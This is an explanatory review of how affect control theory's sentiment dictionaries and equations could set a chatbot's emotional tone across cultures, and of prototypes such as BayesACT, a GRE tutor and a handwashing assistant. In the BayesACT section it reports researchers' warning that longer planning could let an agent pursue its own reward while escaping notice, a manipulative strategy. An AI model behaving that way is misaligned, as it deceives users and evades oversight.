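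Individual ratings can vary widely even when their average is precise. In the 2012–2014 survey, 61 people rated the potency of "jeweler" (Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson, 2022, *Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments*). The average was 0.49 with a standard deviation of 1.32, so the margin of error for the average is only about a third of a point. Yet individual ratings ran from -4.3, the bottom of the scale, to 2.5. Even an accurate dictionary average may therefore be little help to a developer in predicting how the next user who mentions a jeweler feels about the word.

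### How far people agree

Much of the evidence favours Heise. He compared women's and men's ratings of all 1,500 Indiana concepts and, using a strict statistical test, found only 30 clear differences across the three dimensions. For example, women rated violence more negatively and "feminist" and "roommate" more positively. Rogers (2013), in *Mapping the Social Ecology of Culture*, describes a study by Wisecup in which a more diverse community sample largely shared the students' sentiments about common identities. However, the sample was small, and Wisecup cautioned that the agreement might partly reflect the choice of familiar roles, such as occupations and relatives.

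The agreement is strongest for evaluation. On potency and activity, Heise found that the Indiana students used the scales in different ways. Some treated power as largely separate from goodness and rated murderers and torture as bad but powerful. Others rated almost everything good as strong and almost everything bad as weak. When Heise ranked the students by this tendency and divided them into thirds, the correlation between evaluation and potency was 0.28 in the lowest third and 0.88 in the highest.

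For some concepts, students at the two extremes gave opposite ratings. The potency of "gunman" was 3.61 in one extreme group and -2.39 in the other. The activity of "considerate" was -1.98 in one and 1.72 in the other, so some students saw consideration as quiet and others as lively. Heise suggests that people who link power with goodness may have used the potency scale as a second evaluation scale. If so, their ratings are a poor measure of how powerful things seem to them, but the dictionary still includes them in its averages. This could be a serious problem for a chatbot, because deferential and guiding replies differ mainly in potency.

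Ethnicity, university and field of study together explained only 5 percent of the variation in the tendency for potency and 6 percent for activity. A developer therefore could not correct for this difference by giving users of different backgrounds different dictionaries.

In a Duke University dissertation, *Explaining Variance in Affect Control Theory*, Curdy (2018) examined the Indiana ratings concept by concept instead of person by person. How much people disagreed about an identity depended on the institution it belongs to, such as business or medicine, and on how difficult the word is, even after Curdy controlled for the respondents' characteristics. This finding is hard to reconcile with Heise's simplifying assumption that a person has absorbed the norms for all familiar concepts equally well. It also means that some entries are more trustworthy than others, but users of the public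 Indiana dictionary cannot tell which, because it gives averages without their spread.

Ratings also differ by social class. *Consensus and Stratification in the Affective Meaning of Human Sociality* (2014), by Jens Ambrasat and colleagues, reports a survey in which 2,849 people in Germany from different socioeconomic groups rated 909 social concepts. Agreement was widespread, but people of high status rated concepts related to intimacy as less positive and less powerful, relative to neutral words, than others did. They also found antisocial concepts more threatening. These differences were subtle, but they concern the warmth of a relationship, which a designer of a companion or counselling chatbot would most want to get right.

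Rogers argues that agreement about sentiments arises in social networks more than in whole societies. She surveyed about 300 students at two universities in the same city, one private and one historically Black, and found that people's social position and connections were related to how closely they matched the prevailing sentiments. In her experiment, about 180 students discussed a sexual harassment complaint online and rated identities such as "flirt" and "victim" before and after. The results suggest that even a short discussion can shift sentiments. She also finds it inconsistent that the theory in practice has separate equations for women and men but for no other groups. According to her, Heise explained that the samples were too small to separate anyone else.

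Members of a subculture may share nearly all of their society's sentiments and differ only on what concerns them most. Police officers, for example, rate themselves as better, and criminals as less bad, than other people do (Heise). Because so few concepts differ, the usual statistical search for groups of like-minded raters can miss a subculture. Choosing a group and measuring its sentiments is more reliable, as Smith-Lovin and Douglass did with their two congregations. Kalkhoff (2002), in *Delinquency and Violence as Affect-Control*, proposes doing this for delinquent subcultures. A researcher who identifies a subculture by its members' crimes cannot then use the subculture to explain those crimes, but ratings provide separate evidence of what the members feel.

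One person may have conflicting feelings about the same identity. *The Moral Structure of Identities*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that people connect "soldier" with both "brave" and "violent", and that a standard profile ignores this ambiguity. Many people probably have similarly mixed feelings about bosses. A user might resent a boss and still want the boss's approval, and a single evaluation near zero would not distinguish this user from an indifferent one.

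### How quickly the ratings age

Mostafavi and colleagues compared the 2012–2014 dictionary with three earlier American ones. For behaviours, the correlations were as follows.

| Earlier survey | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, 2002–2004 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Texas, 1998 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| North Carolina, 1978 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Americans ranked acts from good to bad in almost the same order over 35 years. Their ratings of how active the acts are were much less stable. The 1978 activity ratings match the newest ones better than the 1998 ratings do, so time can't be the whole explanation. Differences between the student populations, the rating programs or the sets of shared words probably contributed.

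Ratings can also change substantially between surveys that correlate highly. For evaluation, the average behaviour moved by 0.68 from the 1978 survey to the newest one, and by 0.54 from the Indiana survey to the newest one. Both shifts are larger than the change in an employee's best act after correcting the boss. A ten-year-old dictionary could therefore still rank acts from cruel to kind but be too inexact for finer adjustments of tone.

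Sentiments about a single concept can change much faster than the average. The researchers who surveyed occupations in 2019 and 2020 collected ratings of 650 just before the COVID-19 pandemic, then asked again about 94, mostly those that people had begun to call "essential". Rogers cites a 14-year Canadian study that found attitudes toward identities quite stable overall, but with enough variation to suggest that important changes had taken place.

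### Estimating profiles without a survey

Surveys are slow and expensive. Mostafavi and colleagues estimate that having at least 25 people rate each of 5,000 words would require more than 125,000 ratings and 400 hours of respondents' time. Researchers have therefore tried to infer profiles from text. Early attempts used word embeddings, long lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the words that appear around them. Words used in similar contexts, such as "dean" and "professor", get similar numbers. Researchers could then estimate a word's profile from the known profiles of words with similar embeddings. This worked well for evaluation and less well for potency and activity. One difficulty was that each word had a single embedding, even though Americans rate "a judge" as good and very powerful but "to judge" someone as bad.

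Mostafavi and colleagues instead adapted BERT, a language model that Google trained on books and Wikipedia and released in 2018. They generated sentences such as "Happy employee greets bossy employer" from words in the 2012–2014 dictionary and trained the model to reproduce the profiles of all five elements. To estimate a new word's profile, they put the word into many such sentences and averaged the model's estimates.

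The researchers tested the model on 360 concepts that they had held back. For identities, its estimates correlated with the survey at 0.89 for evaluation, 0.81 for potency and 0.68 for activity. For behaviours, the correlations were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.79. The researchers conclude that the model can stand in for a new survey because its errors are similar in size to the differences between existing dictionaries. That is a lenient standard, because those dictionaries are up to 35 years apart. On the evaluation of behaviours, the model's average error was 0.73, slightly more than the gap between the newest survey and the 1978 one, although the two comparisons used different sets of words.

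The model's evaluations also vary much less than people's, though the two kinds of variation differ. Its evaluations of "jeweler" had a standard deviation of 0.24 across different sentences, compared with 0.94 across the survey's raters. The model has no setting that represents respondents who are Black, older or have been unemployed. It estimates ratings for new words from the average ratings of a sample that was mostly students at Georgia and Duke, drawing also on English-language books and Wikipedia.

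A developer could also ask a current chatbot for ratings directly. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave five language models words and pictures that people had already rated, and ran each model 20 times to simulate 20 participants. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, matched people's ratings most closely. For words, its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for pleasantness and 0.79 for arousal, which are similar to evaluation and activity. The researchers did not test potency, on which the Indiana students differed so much. The word ratings were first published in 1999, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

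In every comparison, the simulated participants agreed with one another more than real ones did. Running a model 20 times produces repeated answers from one system, so their agreement is not evidence that a population agrees. It is also unclear which population the answers describe. The training text comes from people who write and publish a lot, in some languages far more than others, and developers then adjust the model toward the preferences of other people they choose. The Indiana survey has a narrow sample, but anyone can look up who was in it.

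### What a developer settles by choosing a dictionary

For the user with the humiliating boss, the Indiana dictionary's ratings of bosses and employees would come mainly from business students. Most of them had worked part-time, but 35 percent had never held a full-time job and another 27 percent had held one for less than six months. They knew how people talk about bosses, and many were probably preparing to become one. People who have worked under bosses for twenty years might give the same ratings, but the survey did not include them. A developer could survey them on the few dozen identities and acts that matter most for a workplace chatbot, which would not cost much with 30 or 40 raters per concept.

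The developer also has to decide which words to use in the survey and in the calculation. "Boss", "manager" and "bully" can refer to the same person, but each has its own entry. If the user writes in another language, someone must choose how to translate each word and the adjectives on the scales. Users don't see these choices and have no chance to object to them.

Individual ratings make some of the choices easier to check, and actdata now provides them for several surveys from 2015 onward, with the respondents' gender, race and age where available. A developer can use them to look for split opinions before trusting an average and to calculate separate profiles for groups that are large enough.

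A developer can easily mix data from different dates. Taking "boss" from the 2012–2014 survey and "chatbot" from Shank and colleagues' 2025 study, for example, combines two populations and two periods in a single event. Feelings about chatbots are also likely to change faster than feelings about bosses, as more people use chatbots and read about their failures. It would make sense to ask about chatbots every year or after a major scandal, and about bosses perhaps once a decade, with a small sample in between to detect any shift.

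## How far sentiments and emotional rules differ between cultures

A developer with users in several countries needs to know how much of the calculation changes between countries. People in different countries may have different sentiments about bosses and employees. They may also combine those sentiments differently when they judge an event, in which case the developer would need new equations as well as a new dictionary. And they may follow different rules about which emotions to show, to whom and how strongly.

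### The same words in different dictionaries

The American raters in the Indiana survey gave "student" a potency of 0.7 and "professor" 1.8. Asghar and colleagues compare these figures with a Japanese dictionary, in which "professor" is also 1.8 but "student" is -0.21. The gap between professor and student is therefore 1.1 points in the American data and 2.0 in the Japanese.

Suppose an event makes a student seem slightly powerful, with a potency of 1.0. This adds (1.0 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to the deflection with the American figure and (1.0 + 0.21)² = 1.46 with the Japanese one. The second amount is nearly three-quarters of the total deflection of "employee corrects boss". A chatbot tutor using the American figure could carry on as before, but with the Japanese figure the equations would tend to produce a next reply that takes back some authority, such as instructing the student instead of deferring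 to the student's view.

The same reply would not leave both students at 1.0, although this comparison assumes it does. In the American equations, about two-thirds of a recipient's starting potency carries over into the impression. A student who starts 0.91 lower therefore ends about 0.6 lower, at roughly 0.4, and adds about 0.36 to the deflection. That is still four times the American amount, but much less than the 1.46 calculated with both students at 1.0.

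Both figures are also old, with the Indiana ratings dating from 2002 to 2004 and the Japanese ones from 1989 to 2002. Most of the ordinary roles in the Japanese data were probably rated in 1989. The raters in both countries were students judging their own role, so modesty may have lowered the Japanese figure. Translation matters too, since Japanese has different common words for a university student (*gakusei*) and a school pupil (*seito*). Asghar and colleagues also use a second American figure for "student", 0.3, in the same paper without explaining the difference. Using 0.3 would raise the American contribution from 0.09 to 0.49.

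Cultures can differ more in how they rate acts than in how they rate roles. actdata includes ratings by women at a Canadian university in the early 1980s and by residents of Rabat, Morocco, in 2014 and 2015.

| Act | Evaluation, Ontario | Evaluation, Rabat | Potency, Ontario | Potency, Rabat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abandon | -2.84 | -1.81 | 0.06 | -1.03 |
| abuse | -3.03 | -2.62 | 1.21 | -1.96 |
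| accuse | -1.73 | -1.88 | 0.97 | -0.97 |
| address | 1.36 | 1.52 | 0.36 | 1.26 |

The two groups largely agree about which acts are bad, but the Canadians rated abusing someone as powerful and the Moroccans rated it as weak, a gap of more than three points. Some of this may come from how people use the scale, since some of the Indiana students also rated almost everything bad as weak. A system using the Canadian ratings would still treat an abusive boss as forceful, while one using the Moroccan ratings would treat the same boss as feeble.

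In Rabat, "admonish" has the profile (2.58, 2.09, -1.40), almost the same as "advise" at (2.27, 2.02, -1.47). The Arabic word that raters saw probably meant something closer to giving sincere counsel. But if a developer passed the English label to a language model, the chatbot might scold the humiliated user.

### How large the differences are overall

Comparing cultures on a few striking words can exaggerate how far they differ. The broadest evidence comes from Osgood's project, in which teenage boys around the world rated 620 concepts, with 40 boys rating each concept in each community. Most of the data were later lost, but a printout covering 17 communities survived. Heise (2014) analysed it in *Cultural variations in sentiments* and found that the typical straight-line distance between two cultures' profiles for the same concept, across the three dimensions, was 1.1 to 1.2 points. That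 is slightly more than the step from "slightly good" to "quite good". The largest gap was 5.0 points, between Germany and Malaysia on "wine".

Agreement was again strongest for evaluation. Nearly every pair of cultures had a correlation of at least 0.51 on that dimension, while the correlations for activity ran from -0.18 to 0.80. Heise also built imaginary cultures by shuffling each community's ratings among the concepts, and these differed from one another more than the real ones did. He concluded that people everywhere share much of their feeling about most concepts, for example that mothers are good and children are weak.

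The differences between cultures are small compared with the difference between a mother and an enemy, but they can still produce sizeable deflection when the equations square them. If an event perfectly confirmed all three sentiments in one culture, and people in a typical second culture formed the same impressions of it, the actor, act and recipient would each add about 1.2 to 1.4 to the deflection in the second culture, or around 4 in total. This is twice the figure for "employee corrects boss". The true figure would probably be lower, because impressions shift along with the sentiments, as they did for the student.

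Heise used Interact to see whether such differences would change behaviour. He simulated a storekeeper's first act towards a customer in all 17 communities and among Indiana men surveyed in 2004, and sorted the results into five patterns. The storekeeper was egalitarian in one group of cultures, businesslike in another and servile in Yugoslavia. White Americans from Osgood's project shared a pattern with Germany and Brazil, but the Indiana men shared one with Iran and Malaysia. American feelings about shopping may have changed in the forty years between the surveys, or the difference may come from the labels, because the simulation used "merchant" and "customer" for the Indiana men and "storekeeper" and "most people" for everyone else. Heise did not compare the predictions with what happens in real shops.

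National averages may also describe individuals better in some countries than in others. In *Affective meanings of stereotyped social groups in cross-cultural comparison*, Schröder, Rogers and colleagues (2013) examined feelings about social groups in the United States, Germany and Japan. People agreed considerably within each culture and less across cultures, but Japanese participants agreed with each other less than Americans or Germans did. A Japanese dictionary might therefore be a less accurate guide to an individual Japanese user's feelings than an American dictionary is to an American's.

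### Whether people combine sentiments in the same way

Heise applied equations from the United States to every shop, and acknowledged that this might cause errors. Herman Smith, Takanori Matsuno and Michio Umino had tested the assumption for Japan in *How Similar Are Impression-Formation Processes among Japanese and Americans?* (1994), using the method of the American studies. According to actdata, the paper describes ratings of 403 identities and 307 behaviours by 25 men and 25 women at one national university.

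Smith's Japanese equations share the main features of the American ones. General sentiments carry over into impressions, and people judge actors largely by how good their acts are. But the Japanese equations have fewer significant terms, and fewer that multiply three ratings together, according to *Arabic Impression Change* (Kriegel 2013). Smith and colleagues link their results to other research in which East Asians explain behaviour more by the situation and less by a person's character. If this is right, Japanese observers may be slower than Americans to decide that a boss who humiliates someone is simply a bully.

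Smith's group also found that women and men differed much more in Japan than in American studies, in both the sentiments and the equations. A developer who used one Japanese set for everybody would lose those differences. The summary of a later research grant, on the funding database Grantome, contains the stronger claim that Japanese people characterise identities with "an entirely different set of heuristics". That would affect predicted emotions in particular, because the theory derives them from how people combine a trait or feeling with a role.

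Work on Arabic began with Bernadette Smith's 1980 dissertation, in which male immigrants from Egypt and Lebanon rated 88 sentences. In *Impressions from events*, a chapter from the 1980s reissued in 2016, Smith-Lovin compared the Arabic results with those of two earlier American studies, a Belfast study and Smith-Lovin's own study. Evaluation worked very similarly in all five studies. Potency and activity also worked similarly for all the English speakers, but substantially differently for the Arabic speakers.

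Kriegel produced the first full set of Arabic equations. Respondents rated the participants and acts in 128 events written in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language that educated speakers of different dialects share. Of the 56 respondents, 31 met the standards for careful responses. All were immigrants in the United States. Twenty-six were men, and 28 had been in the country for five years or less.

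In the Arabic equations, how good an actor seems after an act depends more on the goodness of the act (0.38) than on how good the actor seemed before (0.25). In English, the two have nearly equal weight. The balance term, which makes actors seem better when they are kind to good people or cruel to bad ones, is less than half as strong in Arabic as in English. A few effects also change direction. For example, a powerful act makes its recipient seem weaker in English (-0.14) but stronger in Arabic (0.08). Leaving aside the smaller terms, a firm reply with a potency of 2 would lower the humiliated user's perceived potency by 0.28 points in English and raise it by 0.16 in Arabic, so the same advice might seem belittling in English but strengthening in Arabic.

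The published version of the study, which Kriegel and Abdul-Mageed wrote with six colleagues, also reports that nice behaviour makes actors seem more powerful in Arabic but less powerful in English. In Kriegel's thesis, however, this effect is small and is no longer statistically significant in the simplified Arabic model.

Both versions describe the Arabic equations as simpler than the English ones, with starting sentiments that carry over less. Much of this difference could come from the methods. Kriegel used only 128 events, too few to detect many of the effects that Heise found in the larger American study. The American study also used average ratings, which are easier to predict than the individual ratings Kriegel analysed. Changes in the direction of effects are harder to explain this way, but the evidence for them comes from only 31 people. Kriegel calls for validation studies before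 anyone relies on the equations.

Kriegel also reports that the German and Canadian equations resemble the American ones, while the Chinese equations seem to have more three-way terms. In all these cultures, people think better of someone who does good things. Developers need to know the effects of power and energy to decide how firm or lively a reply should be, but these effects are less certain.

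Cultures may also differ in how much the other person in an interaction influences behaviour. Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Zhao (2020), in *The role of the other*, ran simulations for the United States, China, Egypt and Morocco. They describe an interaction partner's identity and actions as shaping a person's behaviour more in Egypt and Morocco than in the United States. If so, whether the user sees the chatbot as a friend or an assistant may matter more in those two countries.

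### Feeling an emotion and showing it

The theory's emotion equations predict what a person feels, but a reply shows what someone expresses, and people often express more than they feel, less, or a different emotion. Heise's storekeeper simulation left out this difference because Interact drew the predicted feelings directly onto the faces of the merchant and the customer.

Psychologists call the norms that govern this step display rules. In a 1972 experiment, Wallace Friesen showed Japanese and American participants stressful films and recorded their faces. The Japanese participants tended to mask disgust, fear, sadness and anger when the experimenter was watching, but showed these emotions freely when they were alone. An equation that correctly predicted their distress would have matched their facial expressions only when they were alone.

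Nobody has settled which of these situations a chat with a machine resembles. A user who treats the chatbot as a diary may tell it everything, but one who treats it as a listener may call a humiliation "a little awkward". A system that infers feelings from words alone would conclude that the second user was barely upset.

The psychologist David Matsumoto asked Americans and Japanese how appropriate it would be to show different emotions in different social situations. Americans were more accepting than Japanese of showing negative emotions to people close to them, while Japanese were more accepting of showing them to outsiders. A single chatbot setting such as "restrained for Japanese users" would miss this difference, and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as an insider or an outsider.

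In several studies by Matsumoto and others, Americans also judged the same facial expressions to be more intense than Japanese people did. The two groups differed in how strong they thought the expression looked, not in how strongly they thought the person felt. Matsumoto has since argued that the evidence does not support the common view that Japanese people are collectivists and Americans are individualists. If so, developers who fill gaps in their data by deducing a tone from such labels may choose the wrong one. Schröder and colleagues, by contrast, use individualism and similar national traits to interpret the differences they found.

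Most of this research concerns faces, whereas chatbots communicate mostly in text. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) compares how pleasantness and emotional intensity go together in American posts on Twitter/X and Chinese posts on Weibo. These posts are closer to what a chatbot writes, although people may express themselves differently in public than in a private conversation.

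### The emotions people value

Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford University, studies ideal affect, her term for how people want to feel as opposed to how they do feel. Much of her work compares North America with East Asia. European Americans, for example, tend to value excitement more than Hong Kong Chinese do, and this affects whom they find friendly. In her research on smiles, both groups recognised smiling faces as happy, but European Americans judged people with broad, excited smiles to be friendlier than Hong Kong Chinese participants did. By analogy, a reply full of exclamation marks may seem warm to one user and pushy to another, even if both can tell that the reply is meant to be kind.

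Ideal affect also gives a reply a different aim from low deflection. Confirming the identities of the boss and the employee may leave the user feeling as an employee usually feels. But a user who values calm may want to become calm, and one who values excitement may want to feel ready for a fight. The deflection formula includes neither goal.

Batja Mesquita, a psychologist at KU Leuven in Belgium, treats emotions as something that happens between people as much as inside them. In *Do Our Emotions Have a Culture?*, an interview by Naudet (2026), she recalls moving from the Netherlands to the United States and feeling uneasy when Americans constantly praised and thanked her. She says Americans try to make one another feel special, whereas the Dutch assume that nobody is more special than anybody else, so a Dutch person who receives praise has no customary way to respond. If a Dutch user had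 been embarrassed in front of their boss, a chatbot that told them how brave and impressive they had been could embarrass them again.

Masuda, Mesquita and colleagues (2008) showed Japanese and Western participants cartoons of a person surrounded by others. The surrounding faces influenced how the Japanese participants judged the central person's emotion, but not how the Westerners did. The humiliated user was also surrounded by others, the colleagues who saw it happen. If the user's feelings depend partly on theirs, a reply that discusses only the boss and the employee leaves out part of what hurts.

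The insult may also be more serious in some cultures. Maitner and colleagues (2017) build on research into cultures of honour, where people must actively defend their reputations and may react more strongly to insults. They consider whether people in these cultures also react more strongly to insults against their social groups. In such a culture, soothing the user could seem to deny that anything serious had happened.

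### Whether three numbers are enough

A defender of affect control theory could express much of this in EPA profiles. Tsai's contrast between excitement and calm lies mainly on the activity dimension, and a population that values calm should give "calm" a higher evaluation. The theory has equations for combining such a word with a role, so a developer could enter the chatbot as a "calm friend". Researchers can also collect ratings of displays, and actdata includes American students' ratings of 98 nonverbal behaviours.

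The theory might explain Mesquita's unease. If Dutch people rate colleagues and friends as close equals, lavish praise would disturb that equality and produce deflection, as the expert's compliment does for the novice. Testing this would require Dutch ratings of those roles and of acts such as "praise" and "flatter".

Evidence from outside the theory also supports the dimensions. In 2007 Johnny Fontaine and colleagues analysed 144 features of emotions, including facial expressions, bodily changes and judgements of the situation. They found three dimensions that correspond to evaluation, potency and activity, and a fourth, surprise or unpredictability, which an EPA profile leaves out. This omission could matter to the user, because a first attack from a boss who had always been friendly calls for a different conversation from the latest of many attacks.

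Adding a dimension would do less to repair other losses. Display rules depend on the situation. For example, people may show anger to a stranger but hide it from a colleague, or cry alone but smile in company. A developer could represent each condition with a separate role or setting, but would then need ratings for all of them. A single evaluation score also cannot record mixed feelings, and Americans and Canadians tend to rate emotions as more purely good or purely bad than Chinese and Koreans do. Shame and guilt are probably close together on all three dimensions, yet a person who feels guilty may want to make amends, while one who feels ashamed may want to hide.

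On this evidence, EPA profiles can probably capture broad differences in how warm, firm or lively people expect a friend or counsellor to be. They do not specify when a person may show an emotion, or how showing it affects the relationship. A chatbot would need separate rules for that, based on evidence from the people who will use it.

### Choosing a dictionary for one user

Suppose the humiliated user grew up in Rabat, works in Germany for a German boss and writes to the chatbot in English. The language of the message points to an American dictionary, the user's location to a German one and the user's upbringing to a Moroccan one. If the user has also asked for short, direct answers, that preference may not match any of the three.

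Researchers who use the theory conventionally define cultures by language, as Kriegel explains. For this user, that convention gives the least plausible answer, since English may be only the language of the office. The convention is also doubtful for Arabic, which people speak in more than 50 countries and many dialects. Duke Today (2011) reported that Smith-Lovin's team was preparing to extend its research to Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia, partly to learn how far people share reactions across the Arabic-speaking world. A translator had spent nearly a week checking the survey and found many unclear or incorrect terms.

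Country doesn't reliably predict a community's sentiments either. In Heise's analysis of the 17 communities, the sentiments of white and Black Americans differed slightly more (33.6) than those of white Americans and Germans (32.8). Delhi and Calcutta differed more than many pairs of nations, and the communities did not group well by region or religion.

The German dictionary is particularly weak for this user. The Affect Control Theory Website's *Dictionaries of Affective Meanings* records that the 2007 survey excluded 83 people because German was not their mother tongue. The Indiana survey also used only people who had lived in the United States at 16. These rules are reasonable for measuring the culture that most residents grew up in, but they exclude many migrants who now live in those countries. The Arabic equations have the opposite problem, because they come entirely from people who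 had left the Arabic-speaking world. Kriegel warns that American culture may have influenced their answers.

Many users have no suitable dictionary. *Data sets for simulation*, a list for users of Interact, covers the United States, Canada, China, Egypt, Germany, Japan, Morocco and Northern Ireland, along with a joint French and German set. actdata adds Calcutta. For a user from Nigeria, Brazil or Indonesia, the developer would have to decide which other population is close enough and use its sentiments instead.

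A more careful system might choose a dictionary for each part of the problem. German sentiments about bosses and employees could help predict how the user's colleagues saw the incident and how the boss would react to a complaint, while the user may have learned in Rabat what to expect from a friend who offers comfort. However, researchers estimate each set of equations from people who share a language, and nobody has estimated one for a person who combines two cultures in this way. The right combination may also change over time, since migrants' emotional lives change as they live among people from another culture, a process Mesquita studies as emotional acculturation.

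Asking the user avoids some of this guesswork. A user's request for calm, direct replies is better evidence of the tone they want than their nationality or language setting. But it reveals little about how they feel about bosses, and people can't always predict what they will want after being humiliated. The chatbot could also ask, after its first reply, whether the user wants comfort, advice or just someone to listen, because none of the dictionaries can show what a particular user wants that day.

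## Chatbots and assistants that have used the theory

Most systems built on affect control theory estimate the tone users want from what they write, click or do with their hands, rather than asking them. Examples include an exam tutor, a handwashing assistant for people with dementia, a life coach and a storytelling robot. Each system has to convert human behaviour into an EPA profile, use the theory's equations to calculate a profile for its response, and convert that profile into words or gestures. Most of the difficulties arise in the two conversions, which the theory does not supply.

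### How BayesACT infers who the user is

Interact needs both identities to calculate anything, and it treats them as certain. This works poorly for a chatbot, because users may see it as a friend, a servant or a search engine and seldom say which. Hoey and colleagues therefore designed BayesACT, a probabilistic version of the theory that starts with many possible identities and narrows them down during the interaction.

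BayesACT stores these possibilities as a set of guesses, 300 by default. Each guess combines a profile for the user, a profile for the program's own role, the current impressions and the state of the task. After the program acts, the equations predict for each guess how such a user would respond. When the real response arrives, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it well and less to the others. It then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to these weights. If the user's identity is still uncertain, the program also adds random variation so that it does not settle too early on a wrong answer.

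If the weight is split evenly between boss-like and patient-like identities, and a curt order is three times as likely from a boss, then one such order raises the boss-like share to three-quarters and a second raises it to nine-tenths.

In BayesACT, deflection determines how likely a response is. Under the default settings, the probability of a combination of identities, act and impressions is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the deflection, so each additional point makes the combination about 2.7 times less likely. A second factor makes sudden changes of identity improbable. If a usually friendly user sends one rude message, BayesACT can treat it as an unusual act by the same person instead of immediately reclassifying the user as an enemy.

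The program also treats the content of an action separately from its emotional tone. A tutor can set the same exercise as a command, at (-0.1, 1.3, 1.6), or as a suggestion, at (1.8, 1.4, 0.8). BayesACT chooses by adding two rewards, one for progress on the task and one for low deflection. A developer can therefore give the program goals that the original theory lacks, such as helping a student pass, but must also decide how much each reward counts. Hoey and colleagues leave that weighting to further research.

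In principle the program can plan several exchanges ahead, which would let a tutor accept some awkwardness now to improve learning later, but the version in the paper plans only one step ahead. The researchers point out that longer planning could find actions that serve the program's own reward while staying close enough to normal behaviour to escape notice. They write that this would make effective manipulative agents possible.

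In simulations, two BayesACT programs, each given only its own identity, usually inferred the other's within about 15 exchanges. They still did so when the researchers added enough noise for "apprehend" to come across as "confide in", but failed at a much higher noise level. When a simulated partner drifted from one identity to another, the program could track slow changes closely, but in an example with faster drift its estimate lagged by about 30 steps.

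These results show that the method works when both sides behave as the theory predicts. Real users may not behave that way. Fifteen exchanges is also a long time in a support conversation, and someone whose boss has just humiliated them might leave after three.

### A tutor and a handwashing assistant

Hoey and colleagues first tried BayesACT with people by using it in a tutor for the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for university graduates. Students answered multiple-choice questions and could then click on a remark, such as a complaint that the question was too hard. A survey of 37 people had supplied a profile for each remark. BayesACT calculated a profile for the tutor's response, and the program picked the closest sentence from a prepared list, for example "Sorry, I may have been too demanding on you." The program therefore did not have to interpret or write free text.

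Twenty people, mostly engineering students, used the tutor for about 20 minutes each. Ten had the BayesACT version and ten had one that chose its tone at random. Mean deflection was 2.9 with BayesACT and 4.5 with the random tutor. The BayesACT group gave significantly better ratings on six of ten survey questions, including how simple and natural the dialogue was and how well the tutor seemed to understand their mood. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the tutor, how emotionally connected they felt to it, or how human it seemed.

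This is some of the best evidence for the theory in a machine, because people judged the result. But the random tutor was a weak comparison. The sentences available to both tutors included "I wonder if you are just too stupid for this", and the random tutor could use it whenever a student made a mistake. The random tutor's users rated their satisfaction at 1.7 out of 5 on average. A tutor that was always polite would have been a harder test. The study also did not measure learning. The researchers assumed that low deflection was linked to faster progress and built that assumption into the tutor's model of the student.

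The same assumption affects the first results on dementia. A system called COACH watches a person washing their hands and plays a recorded prompt when they get stuck. Its prompts always have the same emotional tone, which suits some people better than others. Hoey and colleagues simulated a version in which BayesACT chose the tone. For a simulated person with the identity of a "patient", a fixed neutral tone worked as well as BayesACT. For someone more like an "elder" or a "boss", the fixed tone did significantly worse. But the researchers had programmed the simulated people to follow prompts more readily when deflection was low, so a method that lowers deflection was likely to do better.

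*Affectively Aligned Cognitive Assistance Using Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, by Lin, Czarnuch and colleagues, describes a working prototype from 2014. A depth camera above the sink tracks the user's hands. The program converts the distance between the hands into potency, since an open posture suggests power, and their speed into activity. It leaves evaluation neutral because that dimension is the hardest to measure. BayesACT then selects one of 30 short videos, in which a virtual caregiver gives one of six prompts in one of five styles, such as bossy, motherly or bored. The 27 people who had rated the videos agreed strongly about how pleasant the caregiver was, but much less about how powerful or lively the caregiver was.

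An actor tested the prototype twice, once with open, quick movements and once with closed, slow ones. The more powerful user received less forceful and livelier prompts, as the theory predicts for someone who expects respect. But the researchers had also started the program with different estimates of the user, close to "elder" in one test and "lonesome elder" in the other, so the difference in tone could have come partly from those settings.

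The program's estimate of how good the user was also changed a great deal, although the camera supplied no information about this. In the second test, the estimate started at -0.64 and averaged 1.13. The equations must have produced this rise from the hand movements and the program's friendly prompts. A chatbot could make a similarly confident estimate of its user from equally little evidence. No one with dementia took part in either study.

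### From a sentence to a profile and back

Asghar and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use the theory to generate dialogue. Their system accepts any sentence and uses DeepMoji, a program trained on 1.2 billion tweets containing emojis, to estimate how likely each of 64 emojis is to accompany it. Two people had given every emoji an EPA profile, and the system averages these profiles, weighted by the estimated probabilities. It enters the average into the theory's equations as the user's act to calculate a target profile for the reply. A neural network then writes a sentence to match both the prompt and the target.

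Three judges checked the first conversion on 100 lines of film dialogue and approved 73.9 percent of the profiles. "I hate you" received the profile (-1.63, 0.85, 0.49), close to "malign" and "injure", which seems right. "I quit" received an almost neutral profile, closest to the acts "search" and "smirk at". The despairing line "there is nothing for me here anymore" was closest to "flee".

A deeper problem is that an emoji mostly shows how the writer feels, while the theory's equations require a measure of what the writer is doing to the listener. Asghar and colleagues assume that the feeling and the act have the same profile. This works for an angry order to make tea, because both are unpleasant and forceful, but not for the user with the humiliating boss. "I hate my boss" would probably attract many of the same emojis as "I hate you", even though the user is confiding in the chatbot, which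 is a friendly act. The equations would treat the message as an attack and calculate a reply to someone who had just mistreated the chatbot.

The conversion back into words was much less successful. The researchers tried two kinds of network, one of which added randomness to vary its replies. In a test on 100 prompts with targets chosen by hand, only 23.1 percent of replies from the simpler network and 27.6 percent from the other fitted both the prompt and the target. Nearly 30 percent fitted neither. Asked to "encourage" someone who said there was nothing left for them, the more varied network wrote "it's not too late to try". Asked to "avoid" an invitation to have a drink, it wrote "there is something on the clouds".

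The training data may explain some of these failures. The networks learned from about 200,000 pairs of lines from films. For the full system, the researchers labelled each reply with the profile that the theory recommended, whatever the reply's tone. If they treated the characters as friends, they could give a furious reply a label suited to thanking or kissing. Training on such labels would do little to teach a network which tone goes with which profile. The researchers acknowledge that much of the film dialogue fitted neither of the relationships they tested.

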